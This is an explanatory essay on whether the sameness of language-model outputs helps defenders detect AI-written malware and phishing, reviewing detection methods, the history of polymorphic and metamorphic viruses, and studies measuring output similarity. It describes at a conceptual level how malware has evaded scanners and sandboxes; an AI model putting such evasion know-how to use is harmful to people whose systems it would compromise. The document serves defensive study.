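# Does the homogeneity of language model outputs make misuse easier to detect?

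## Why might similar outputs be easier to detect?

A language model often gives similar answers when asked the same thing several times, and different models often give answers similar to one another's. Researchers call this homogeneity. Criminals use language models to write malware (malicious software) and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. If the models keep writing these in much the same way, defenders might recognize them more easily.

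Similarity among malicious outputs helps a defender only if the harmless items passing through the same mail server or code repository look different. More generally, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that variation is good or bad depending on the task. Ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" should be identical, for example, while ten short stories should differ.

### How a model picks its words

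Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution more peaked when low and flatter when high. The software then draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

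*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service assistant has read "refund order please" and has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives them probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The most likely move is to look up the order, but the software will draw a different one more than a third of the time. The chance that two separate runs make the same move is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 47%.

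A model draws hundreds of tokens to write a full answer, so two long answers will rarely match word for word, but they can still share short phrases. Suppose that, at every step, the model gives one token a probability of 95%. The five-token phrase made of these likely tokens would then appear in 77% of answers, while the 200-token answer made of them would appear about once in 28,500. Real probabilities vary a great deal from step to step, but a phrase, a variable name or a comment can still recur constantly across answers that all differ as a whole.

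Within-model repetition is similarity among one model's answers to the same request, and cross-model similarity is similarity among different models' answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found both in open-ended writing. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, eight times each, to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak", which shows both kinds of similarity.

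Mode collapse is a model's tendency to put most of its probability on a few typical answers when many would do. It is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines it as outputs being more alike on average than those of the target they are compared with, and reports that some models vary more than the target on some datasets. So a given model may not be repetitive on a given kind of request.

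### Ten scripts that rename files

Defenders can exploit similarity in several ways, and a harmless example shows how they differ. Suppose a company's staff have collected ten scripts (small programs) over the years, each of which renames the photographs in a folder by date. Eight of the ten contain the same odd comment, "Now let's give every photo a nicer name".

A signature is a pattern that identifies something already known. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines signatures to include a string of bytes in a virus and, more broadly, a set of characteristics that can identify "known malware and some new variants of known malware". A rule that searches for the odd comment is a signature. It finds eight of the ten scripts and will find any later script that contains the comment. It misses the other two, and it will wrongly match an unrelated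 program whose author copied the line.

Clustering doesn't require a rule written in advance. Software compares the scripts with one another and groups the similar ones. Here it would probably group the eight and leave out the other two. The grouping doesn't explain why the eight are similar. They may have one author, eight authors who copied from one tutorial, or eight authors who used the same language model.

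Behavioral detection examines what a program does rather than its text. The analyst runs each script in a sandbox, a controlled environment that restricts what the script can access, and records its actions. All ten scripts list the contents of a folder and rename the files in it. This behavior is an invariant, a feature that every variant shares, so a behavioral rule based on it would catch all ten. The rule would also flag legitimate programs that do the same thing, such as photo organizers.

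Working security products combine these methods. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a NIST publication, explain that antivirus software relies mainly on characteristics of known malware, so it does very well against known programs and less well against customized ones. Other tools monitor running processes and changes to files. Homogeneity matters most for methods that analyze an item's text because, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks, AI changes how attackers write code but not how the code runs.

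### The argument for a defensive advantage

The case that sameness helps defenders has four steps:

1. A model that answers many similar requests produces the same phrases, names and structures again and again.
2. The samples that defenders have already collected therefore predict features of samples they have not yet seen.
3. A rule built on those features will catch many of the unseen samples too.
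4. An attacker who uses a model to turn out thousands of variants gains less than the number suggests, because one rule may cover most of them.

The argument depends most on the move from step 1 to step 2, which assumes that seen and unseen samples come from the same or similar distributions. If eight of ten scripts contain the same odd comment, a reasonable guess is that about 80% of future scripts from that source will too. Ten scripts is a small sample, though, and a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 49% to 94%. More samples would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't help if the attacker switches to another model, asks for something different, or edits the results by hand, because the old samples would no longer represent the attacker's scripts.

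In step 3, a byte-for-byte signature works only if the outputs repeat some piece of text exactly. If a model repeats only its general plan and words it differently each time, the defender needs a rule that tolerates changes in wording, and such a rule is more likely to match innocent material.

Security companies have made a version of this argument. Microsoft (2025) described a phishing campaign it blocked that August, in which the attackers disguised the working part of an attachment as business vocabulary. Microsoft's AI assistant judged that a language model had probably written the code, citing its long descriptive names, generic comments and over-engineered structure, among other things. Microsoft concluded that such artifacts "can become new detection signals". This campaign is weak evidence, however. An AI system made the judgment about authorship, and the attackers did not confirm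 it. By Microsoft's account, the emails were stopped because of how the sender had addressed them, the type of file and the web domain behind the link, none of which had anything to do with AI.

### Three questions that people confuse

"Detecting AI-written malware" can mean at least three things, and homogeneity bears differently on each.

Homogeneity could make it easier to tell whether AI wrote something, if AI outputs resemble one another and differ from what people write. Similarity across models helps because a habit common to all of them would mark any model's output as AI-written. The second condition can fail, because people also write predictable prose and boilerplate code.

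Repetition within a model's outputs most directly helps show whether items share a source. If a hundred phishing emails have the same unusual turns of phrase, an analyst has some reason to treat them as one campaign. Attribution goes further and tries to identify the model or model family that produced an item. Similarity across models makes this harder, because if every model outputs "oak", that word doesn't help identify which one was used. Even identifying the model would not identify the attacker, since millions of people may use the same one.

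Homogeneity has no direct bearing on whether an item is malicious. The ten renaming scripts are very similar, and all are harmless. Similarity can only help extend a judgment about one item to others like it. If an analyst has established that one program in a tight cluster steals passwords, the rest deserve suspicion, provided that the cluster does not also contain ordinary programs.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes a related distinction about student essays. Judging that an essay resembles machine prose, working out how it was written, and vouching that a named student wrote it are separate tasks, and each needs its own evidence. He warns that confusing them can lead someone to treat a statistical resemblance as grounds for an accusation. A security team that blocks software because it looks AI-written runs a similar risk.

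### How to read a detector's scores

Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. The most common summary of a detector's performance is AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). For a detector of AI-written text, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written item scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every AI-written item scores higher than every human-written one.

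AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in use. Suppose 10% of human-written items score higher than every AI-written item, and the other 90% score lower than every AI-written item. The AUROC is 0.9, which sounds good, but any threshold low enough to catch a single AI-written item will also flag at least 10% of the human-written ones.

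That last figure is a false positive rate, the share of harmless or human-written items that a detector wrongly flags. A mail server that handles a million legitimate messages a day and wrongly flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms. Souppaya and Scarfone similarly warn that a badly written signature can block harmless activity. For this reason, *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, treats AUROC as secondary. Its main measure is the share of AI-written texts that a detector catches when it may flag no more than 1% of human-written ones. It notes that a detector with a respectable AUROC can catch almost nothing under that limit.

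The base rate is the share of examined items that belong to the class being sought, and it affects how often a detector's flags are correct. Schnell calculates that the same detector can be right in 95% of its flags where AI-written essays are common and in 16% where they are rare. The base rate also depends on what is being sought. In a company whose programmers all use AI assistants, AI-written code may be the norm while malicious code remains very rare, so a tool that is good at finding AI-written code would mostly flag legitimate work.

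### The main objection

That last case is central to the main counterargument, which is that attackers are not the only people who use language models. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports that most software developers use AI tools or plan to, and that code from language models already runs in the products of major technology companies. A model's verbal tics appear in the output it gives these developers too.

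In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over code from the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate how much of it was AI-written. The share of files the detector labeled as AI-written ranged from 25% for the language Java to 45% for TypeScript. These percentages are unreliable, because the detector was right only 72% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files. Its precision and recall on that set imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human-written files, which is higher than the 25% of all Java files it labeled as AI-written.

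Their observation about repetition bears more closely on the objection, though it also relies on the detector's labels. Wang and colleagues found near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, and suggest that shared models spread them, rather than shared maintainers. If so, step 1 of the defensive argument holds for innocent programmers as much as for criminals. The researchers suggest that tools could search for a model's habitual mistakes, which form an "error signature". This works for finding insecure code, because the code is insecure whoever asked for it. It doesn't work for finding attackers, because that requires knowing who asked for the code and why.

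Someone who believes in the defensive advantage can answer that a good rule need not target everything a model writes. Requests for password-stealing programs may produce combinations of features that requests for photo-renaming scripts never do, and a rule based on those combinations would leave the photo scripts alone. The setting may also help. In an office where nobody sends scripts by email, an emailed script is already suspicious, and a resemblance to earlier attacks makes it more so. The objection is strongest where the shared features are stylistic, such as the odd comment, which a model might add to either kind of program.

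## How have defenders coped with malware that changes its appearance?

The argument for a defensive advantage assumes that the samples defenders have already collected predict the ones they haven't seen. Virus writers began trying to make that assumption false in the late 1980s. When they changed one part of their programs, defenders looked for another part that had stayed the same.

### Exact copies and scrambled copies

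A computer virus is a program that spreads by copying itself into other programs. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how the earliest viruses were easy to find because they made exact copies of themselves. For each new virus, antivirus researchers picked out a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every infection and was unique to that virus, and scanners searched files for these signatures. Nearly all of these viruses took up less than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program.

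Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus stores most of its code, the body, in scrambled form, along with a short routine that decrypts it when the program runs. The virus usually changes the key with each infection, so the body looks different every time. But the decryption routine has to run first, so it must stay unencrypted, and in the early encrypted viruses it never changed, so scanners searched for it instead of the body.

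This worked, but with some loss of accuracy. Decryption routines are small, some with only 10 or 15 distinct bytes, and a short signature is more likely to turn up in an innocent file. Two particular bytes in a row will appear by chance in about one in 66 random strings of 1,000 bytes, three in about one in 17,000, and four in about one in 4.3 million. Real files aren't random, so false matches are more common than this. To compensate, scanner makers added another check. When a scanner found a possible decryption routine, it tried some simple decryption methods on the suspect data to see whether a virus appeared.

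### The first polymorphic viruses

Virus writers next varied the decryption routine too, which made the virus polymorphic. The first example was probably a virus named 1260, after the number of bytes it added to a file. Fridrik Skulason analyzed it in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin (1990) and found that the longest sequence common to all infected files was three bytes, too short to use as a signature. An online history, *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, names Mark Washburn as the virus's author and puts the longest usable string at two bytes. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) lists Flip, from July 1990, as the first polymorphic virus, but Skulason's analysis of 1260 had appeared in March 1990.

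Skulason nevertheless found two features that never changed. Every infected file began with a jump to a point 1,260 bytes before its end, and the same few decryption instructions always appeared somewhere in the first 39 bytes of the virus, though not always in the same order. A fixed string can't describe instructions whose order varies, but a short program can test for them, so scanners began to include such tests alongside their lists of strings.

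Washburn's viruses spread poorly. Tequila, a Swiss virus that appeared in April 1991, was the first polymorphic virus to affect users on a large scale, according to the next chapter of the same history, *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*.

### One engine, many viruses

In early 1992 a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that other authors could add to their viruses to make them polymorphic. It is the closest parallel in this history to a shared language model, because many people could use one generator to vary their programs.

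Scanners struggled at first. Ször and Ferrie (2001), in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, recall tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most products missed some of the infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a small miss rate was serious because viruses copy themselves. If a user kept replacing the detected files with clean backups, the undetected ones would keep infecting the replacements until every file on the machine carried a copy that the scanner couldn't detect.

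*1992 Michelangelo*, another chapter of the online history, says the better companies quickly shipped detectors that found 90% to 99% of instances, and later ones that found them all. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, detected the viruses by looking for the engine rather than for any particular virus. Once a scanner could recognize one virus that used the engine, it could recognize the others fairly easily. Virus authors noticed this, and only a dozen or two viruses ever used the engine. Botezatu (2008), in a history published by the security company Bitdefender, gives the same explanation for its unpopularity.

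Later engines were harder to deal with. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) warns that different engines often generated similar decryption routines and that many viruses shared an engine, so the routine did not reliably identify the virus in a file. Similarity between language models makes attribution harder in the same way. Some decryption routines also looked so much like ordinary code that the specialized detectors raised false alarms.

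The problem was still small. By mid-1996 researchers knew of 50 mutation engines, 13 of which Symantec had seen in circulation. About 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses, or roughly 400, were polymorphic, and only 20 of those were infecting real users.

### Running the virus until it reveals itself

Writing a separate detector for each polymorphic virus could take days or months. In the mid-1990s several companies adopted generic decryption, which avoided most of this work. The scanner runs a suspect program in an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can do no damage. If the file contains a polymorphic virus, the virus's decryption routine unscrambles its body. The scanner then looks for an ordinary signature in the parts of the simulated memory that have changed.

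Emulation made the number of possible decryption routines almost irrelevant. Some engines could generate billions of billions of billions of routines, but each had to decrypt the same virus body for the virus to work. Nachenberg says that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an engine, while a researcher using generic decryption could detect the resulting virus in minutes.

Scanners that emulated files to find polymorphic viruses had to decide when to stop. Emulating every file for five minutes would catch almost all of these viruses, but it would be too slow to use because most files are clean. If the scanner stopped after a few instructions, it could miss a virus that began with meaningless ones. Nachenberg compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will finish running.

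Symantec judged programs by their behavior as they ran. In one scheme, the scanner gave each file an initial 10% probability of infection and adjusted it while emulating the program. Calculating a result and discarding it raised the estimate, because legitimate programs usually use their results. Calling on the operating system lowered it. The scanner continued until the estimate fell to zero. Symantec's newer product, Striker, instead compared the program with profiles of known viruses, which drew on nearly 500 characteristics, and ruled out each virus once the program did something inconsistent with it. Symantec, describing its own product, says this method is faster and easier to update but gives no detection rates. It also acknowledges that a few viruses already resisted generic decryption, and researchers still had to write detectors for those by hand.

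### Viruses with no fixed body

Emulation depends on the virus having a constant body under its encryption. Metamorphic viruses rewrite the body itself, and those that Ször and Ferrie describe do so to very different degrees. Regswap, from December 1998, changed the least. It kept the same instructions but varied which of the processor's storage slots they used. Much of its code therefore stayed the same, and a signature with blanks for the parts that changed could match every copy. Virus Bulletin's *Solving the metamorphic puzzle* (2006) also recommends using the parts common to every generation of Regswap as detection patterns.

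The Ghost virus, discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines into a different order in each copy, with 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Ször and Ferrie say that search strings could still detect the virus, because shuffling moved the subroutines without changing their contents.

Two other viruses of 2000 were harder to detect. In Evol, even the numerical constants changed, so signatures based on them failed after the third generation. Zperm never rebuilt a constant body, either in the file or in memory. An emulator can take a snapshot of most polymorphic viruses once they are fully decrypted, but complex metamorphic viruses have no point at which this is possible. No search string could find Zperm, so detecting it took an algorithm that analyzed the code.

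Zmist went further. It took apart the program it was infecting, placed its own code among the pieces and rebuilt the whole, so that an analyst could no longer point to one block of the file as the virus. Ször and Ferrie described it in 2001, though some references date it to 2002. Simile followed in March 2002. Its code changed from copy to copy, but it still displayed a message on the user's screen on certain dates, such as 17 March. The message appeared too late to help much with detection, but it illustrates a limit on metamorphism, which rewrites a program's code without changing the program's purpose.

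Defenders looked for ways to undo the changes. In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot calls emulation the most powerful defense against polymorphism, but says it takes a lot of computation and has limits against metamorphic viruses. He instead explores using code optimization techniques to simplify the code. If two variants differ only in padding and roundabout instructions, simplifying them should bring them closer to a common form that a scanner can recognize.

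### New variants from a server

Metamorphic viruses carried the code that rewrote them, so researchers could study that code once they had a copy of the virus. In the mid-2000s criminals began to keep such code on servers they controlled instead. The Stration worm, first reported in September 2006, spread through email attachments and then downloaded new variants of itself. A program on its creators' servers generated these variants as often as every 30 minutes. The Storm worm appeared in January 2007, and its operators' servers also repeatedly re-encoded the program they distributed.

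This made it hard for antivirus companies to keep up, since a narrow signature might be out of date within the hour. Defenders also couldn't take the generator apart, as they had with the Mutation Engine, because they could collect only the server's output. The worms' behavior changed less than their code. Stration continued to disable security features, email itself to new victims and contact servers for updates. Computers infected with Storm joined a botnet, a network of machines that the criminals controlled remotely. Estimates of its size in September 2007 ranged from 1 million to 50 million machines.

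The disguise could also make malware easier to notice. Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and unpacks it at run time. *Similarity-based matching meets Malware Diversity* (Payer, Crane and colleagues, 2014) lists features that can show a file is packed, such as odd internal labels and data too random to be ordinary code. Many scanners can also unpack the output of well-known packers and examine the program inside. But legitimate software makers use packers too, so a packed file isn't necessarily malicious.

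### What an attack cannot do without

While antivirus companies worked on files, researchers in network security asked whether some attacks have parts that attackers can't change. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) studied worms that spread by sending a server a message that exploits a flaw in its software. A virus writer can alter almost every byte of a virus, but the writer of such a worm has less freedom because the message must get the server to run the flawed code. This usually requires certain keywords of the communication protocol, and often a memory address from a small range that works. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen known flaws and found that, for nearly all of them, any successful attack had to include some fixed content.

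These fixed parts are often short and individually common. Every request to a web server contains some of the same keywords, so a rule that looks for one of them would block nearly everything. Polygraph therefore combined several parts. Given a pool of suspicious messages, the software extracted the strings they shared and built signatures from them in three ways: requiring all the strings in any order, requiring them in a particular order, or adding up a score for each string present.

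Newsome and colleagues simulated an ideal attacker by putting random values in every byte that could vary without breaking the attack. They tested the signatures on ten days of real web traffic (125,301 connections) and on a million connections to a DNS server, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. For two of the attacks, the table shows the share of legitimate connections that each signature wrongly flagged.

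| Signature | Web server attack | DNS server attack |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0.33% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Several strings, any order | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Several strings, fixed order | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Scored strings | 0.008% | 0.0023% |

None of the signatures missed an attack. For the web server, the best signature raised one false alarm in the 125,301 connections, while one based on the longest shared string, a routine piece of protocol text, would have blocked almost all of them. The software needed three samples of a worm to produce a correct signature. With only two, it treated coincidental similarities as essential, and the resulting signature missed every new copy.

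Newsome and colleagues tested Polygraph on pools that mixed five worm samples with up to 50 harmless connections. Its clustering step still isolated the worm, and the signatures for the worm caught every copy. At the highest noise levels, however, Polygraph also generated signatures from the harmless web traffic, and these flagged about 1% of legitimate connections.

Van Gundy, Chen and colleagues, in *Feature Omission Vulnerabilities*, point out that Polygraph relies on an assumption that does not hold for every vulnerability. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, derive the signature from the flawed program instead of from samples of the attack, so that it describes every input that could trigger the flaw, however the attacker disguises it.

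### How much can attack code vary?

Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) were much more pessimistic in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*. Shellcode is the code that an attacker injects into a running program. Polymorphic shellcode includes a decoder, typically 30 to 50 bytes long, that unscrambles the rest. Song and colleagues asked whether decoders have enough in common for signatures to cover them all.

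Song and colleagues used each of six existing polymorphic engines to disguise the same shellcode 10,000 times. Some engines left large blocks of identical bytes in every decoder, which a defender could use as a signature. But these blocks differed so much between engines that a signature learned from one wouldn't detect the others. The researchers then ran an automated search for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code in memory, the basic behavior of a decoder. After several weeks, the search had found about two million unique sequences and was still finding more. The sequences were widely scattered, with nothing distinctive in how often each byte value occurred. The researchers concluded that signatures for this kind of code would eventually stop being useful, and that defenders should model normal traffic and treat departures from it as suspicious. They acknowledged that this approach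 can fail, since some attack code will resemble normal traffic by chance.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The search counted any sequence that modified itself, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that full decoders are more constrained. It found two million such sequences out of roughly 10^24 possible ten-byte sequences, which shows that self-modifying code can look like almost anything but doesn't show that most byte sequences are self-modifying code. The finding also concerns only one part of an attack. Polygraph's tests had already used completely random attack code, and its signatures worked because they relied on other parts of the message.

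Decoders behave alike. The dissertation *Generic Detection of Code Injection Attacks* presents a system that runs suspicious network data in an emulator and looks for patterns of behavior typical of shellcode, including decrypting itself. The system needs no signature for a particular attack.

### Can similarity matching survive deliberate variation?

Similarity matching checks whether a new file is close enough to a known one, so it tolerates differences that would defeat an exact signature. To test this method, Payer and colleagues modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it made random choices each time it ran. Compiling the same source repeatedly then gave programs that behaved identically but contained different code. They did this with a set of standard benchmark programs and five small or medium-sized security tools, including a simple backdoor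 and two programs that recover passwords.

Most of the strings that different versions shared were 10 to 20 bytes long, while the average antivirus signature is longer than 25 bytes. Most of the shared strings were also padding or routine code that a scanner couldn't use. On this test, conventional signatures would match only a few versions.

Comparing the mix of instructions worked better for small programs. Payer and colleagues counted how often each type of instruction occurred and computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Versions of the same security tool scored between 0.68 and 0.80, and versions of different tools between 0.27 and 0.43, a large enough gap to distinguish them. The measure was less reliable for larger programs, and the researchers expected it to become less reliable still as more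 harmless programs were added to the comparison.

The third method was BinDiff, a tool that compares how the parts of two programs connect to one another. It usually scored versions of the same program well above different programs. The lowest score for two versions of one program was 31%, while 87 of the 91 pairs of different programs scored below 15%. Payer and colleagues present it as a weakness that versions of the same program never scored above 53.8%, but detection depends on the gap between the two groups of scores. That gap almost vanished for some of the Windows tools. Two versions of the backdoor could score as low as 37.7%, and the backdoor and one of the password tools scored 35.9%. BinDiff was also slow, requiring several minutes of manual work per pair.

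Payer and colleagues conclude that such variation could defeat new detection methods as well. Their experiments don't show this, because they measured how similar files were and did not test detectors that watch programs run. Those detectors examine behavior, which the modified compiler was designed to preserve. But some malware evades them by stopping when it notices signs of a sandbox, and Payer and colleagues judge the tools that detect this evasion too demanding for most consumers' machines.

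### Features that must stay and features that happen to

The number of variants a virus could produce was a poor guide to how hard it was to detect. Ghost had more than three million possible arrangements, yet search strings could still detect it. Detection depended more on whether some recognizable feature had to stay fixed, and it was most reliable when the attack would fail without that feature, as with a worm's protocol keywords or a polymorphic virus's body.

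The marks that engines left in their output were less dependable. Newsome and colleagues generated 100 decryption routines with one widely available engine and found strings that appeared in all of them, but after reading the engine's source code they judged that its developers could remove many of these strings. The repetitions in a language model's output seem closer to this case. A program that steals passwords has to obtain them somehow, whoever or whatever wrote it, but a model need not give its variables the same names each time. Experiments are needed to find out whether the malicious programs that one model writes share a pattern anyway. If an attacker uses a publicly available model, defenders can use it too and collect as many samples as they need, an advantage that those who faced the Storm worm's servers did not have.

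## How alike are the outputs of language models?

Defenders can exploit similarity between outputs only where it exists, and researchers have measured it mainly on harmless material, such as slogans, metaphors, answers to everyday questions and solutions to programming puzzles. The results depend heavily on whether researchers compare ideas, wording or algorithms, and on whether they have a human baseline.

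### Two ways to compare texts

Most studies of generated text compare meanings. They use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Geometrically, each list is an arrow, and the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

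The cosine similarity of two answers is 1 if the arrows representing them point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To score 50 answers to one request, researchers average the similarity of all 1,225 possible pairs.

A simpler measure lists every run of four consecutive characters in each text and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, as Payer and colleagues did with instructions. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain 12 runs each and share seven, which makes 17 distinct runs, so they score 7/17, or 0.41. "Time is a river" and "hours flow by like a stream" express nearly the same idea but score zero because they share no runs.

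A signature that searches for a string depends on shared characters. Most of the published evidence concerns shared meaning.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known measurements come from Jiang and colleagues, who chose 100 open-ended requests from real users' chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each one from each of more than 70 models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

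Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, which they call a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that almost any answers to the same request would score higher than that. Such answers share a topic, a language and usually a length and tone, whoever wrote them.

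Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder test, which measures how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ. They obtained the answers of 43 of the original models from Jiang and colleagues and grouped them by idea, using clustering software for 50 requests and a language model that read the text for 15. The table compares the resulting pairs with the figures Jiang and colleagues report for all pairs.

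| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering software | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that an effect remains, since the original pairs pass it about two to three times as often. The comparison is rough, because the figures for all pairs come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the ordinary method gave figures at least as high.

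The harder test may also be too hard, because its different-idea pairs all come from language models. If the models share a style, it raises these pairs' scores too and hides part of the effect. Settling this would require human answers, which Jiang and colleagues didn't collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

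A defender who groups phishing emails by meaning would have the same problem, because emails that all tell the reader to reset a password will score as similar whether one model or forty people wrote them.

### Counting ideas

In their most striking example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and report that the 1,250 answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request 50 times to each of 15 mostly newer models and used a language model to identify what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets, and 33 other images made up a long tail. In Jiang and colleagues' own data from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. Both datasets therefore have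 one dominant image and many rare ones.

A single number can summarize such a distribution. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that use idea $i$, the effective number of ideas is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four equally common ideas have an effective number of exactly 4. If the shares are instead 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the Shannon entropy is 0.587 nats and the effective number is about 1.8. The distribution is then about as concentrated as one with fewer than two equally common ideas.

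The effective number of time metaphors was 6.23, but 132 answers, most of them from five models, inflated this figure by listing several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used rivers and the effective number was 1.86.

The effective number does not measure how much a defender could catch by recognizing the most common idea. Two ideas with shares of 70% and 30% give an effective number of 1.84, almost the same as in the 85% example, but a rule that recognizes the most common idea would cover 70% of answers instead of 85%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore consider the effective number together with the top share.

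Time was also a topic likely to show similar outputs. Of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it had the least varied answers within each model. The metaphor of time as a river is also very old, and they trace it to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so models that use it may just be repeating what people write.

### Are people more varied?

Parikh avoided embeddings by asking models for one-word answers, which can be checked for exact matches. For comparison, he used the first answer each person gave in older psychological studies that asked people to list examples of a category. In the 14 categories with complete human data, he counted only each model's most frequent answer. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The top answer accounted for 75% of the models' answers and 34% of the people's.

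The human answers came from American undergraduates in about 2004, and Parikh expects that a broader group would have varied more. However, the models varied more than the students when asked to name a country. Their answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others, while 66% of the students named the United States.

In the same 14 categories, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had also given. The models differed from the students in how often they repeated the common answers. Only 31% of the students answered "oak", compared with 95% for the models, so a single "oak" is only about three times as likely to come from a model as from a person.

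*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares longer answers from language models with a human baseline. It uses 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages from a public collection, which has about three volunteer-written answers to each request. The researchers collected 50 answers to each request from each of 23 models whose weights are public. The average cosine similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people.

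The fairest comparison is between how alike different models' answers are and how alike different people's answers are, because nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times and get fresh answers. The gap is 0.093. Models' answers were more alike than people's in all 13 languages except Basque. Some of the smallest models wrote gibberish outside English, which made their answers look varied. If some volunteers used language models to write their replies, people would have looked more like models, and the true gap would be larger.

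These results support both sides of the dispute. People's answers to the same question have a similarity score of 0.657, far above the 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated answers, which means much of the similarity comes from sharing a request. But models' answers are still more alike than people's.

Davey and colleagues also compared runs of four characters. The overlap score was 0.275 for answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from different people. The models' answers were about four times as long, which could raise the overlap by chance, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the scores. So the models' wording overlaps about twice as much as people's, though the models' answers are far less alike in wording than in meaning. Much of the overlap must come from ordinary words, which no signature could use.

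### Where the sameness comes from

The cause of the similarity matters to defenders because it affects how long the patterns in a model's outputs last. Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example requests with good answers. Many then add preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly, and some train the model further on tasks with checkable answers.

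Researchers have usually traced the loss of diversity to the later stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that models' outputs vary less after post-training than before it, a loss researchers attributed to particular training algorithms. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that larger base models are no less diverse than smaller ones, but become less diverse after post-training. It explains this by larger models' ability to fit the narrow set of example answers more closely. Adding more examples reduced diversity further.

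Fortier, Chen and West argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) that the sameness starts in pretraining and that later training mostly reveals it. They measured the similarity of four models' answers to Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests after each stage of training. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and later stages increased the similarity only a little. The requests that drew the most uniform answers were nearly the same from one stage to the next.

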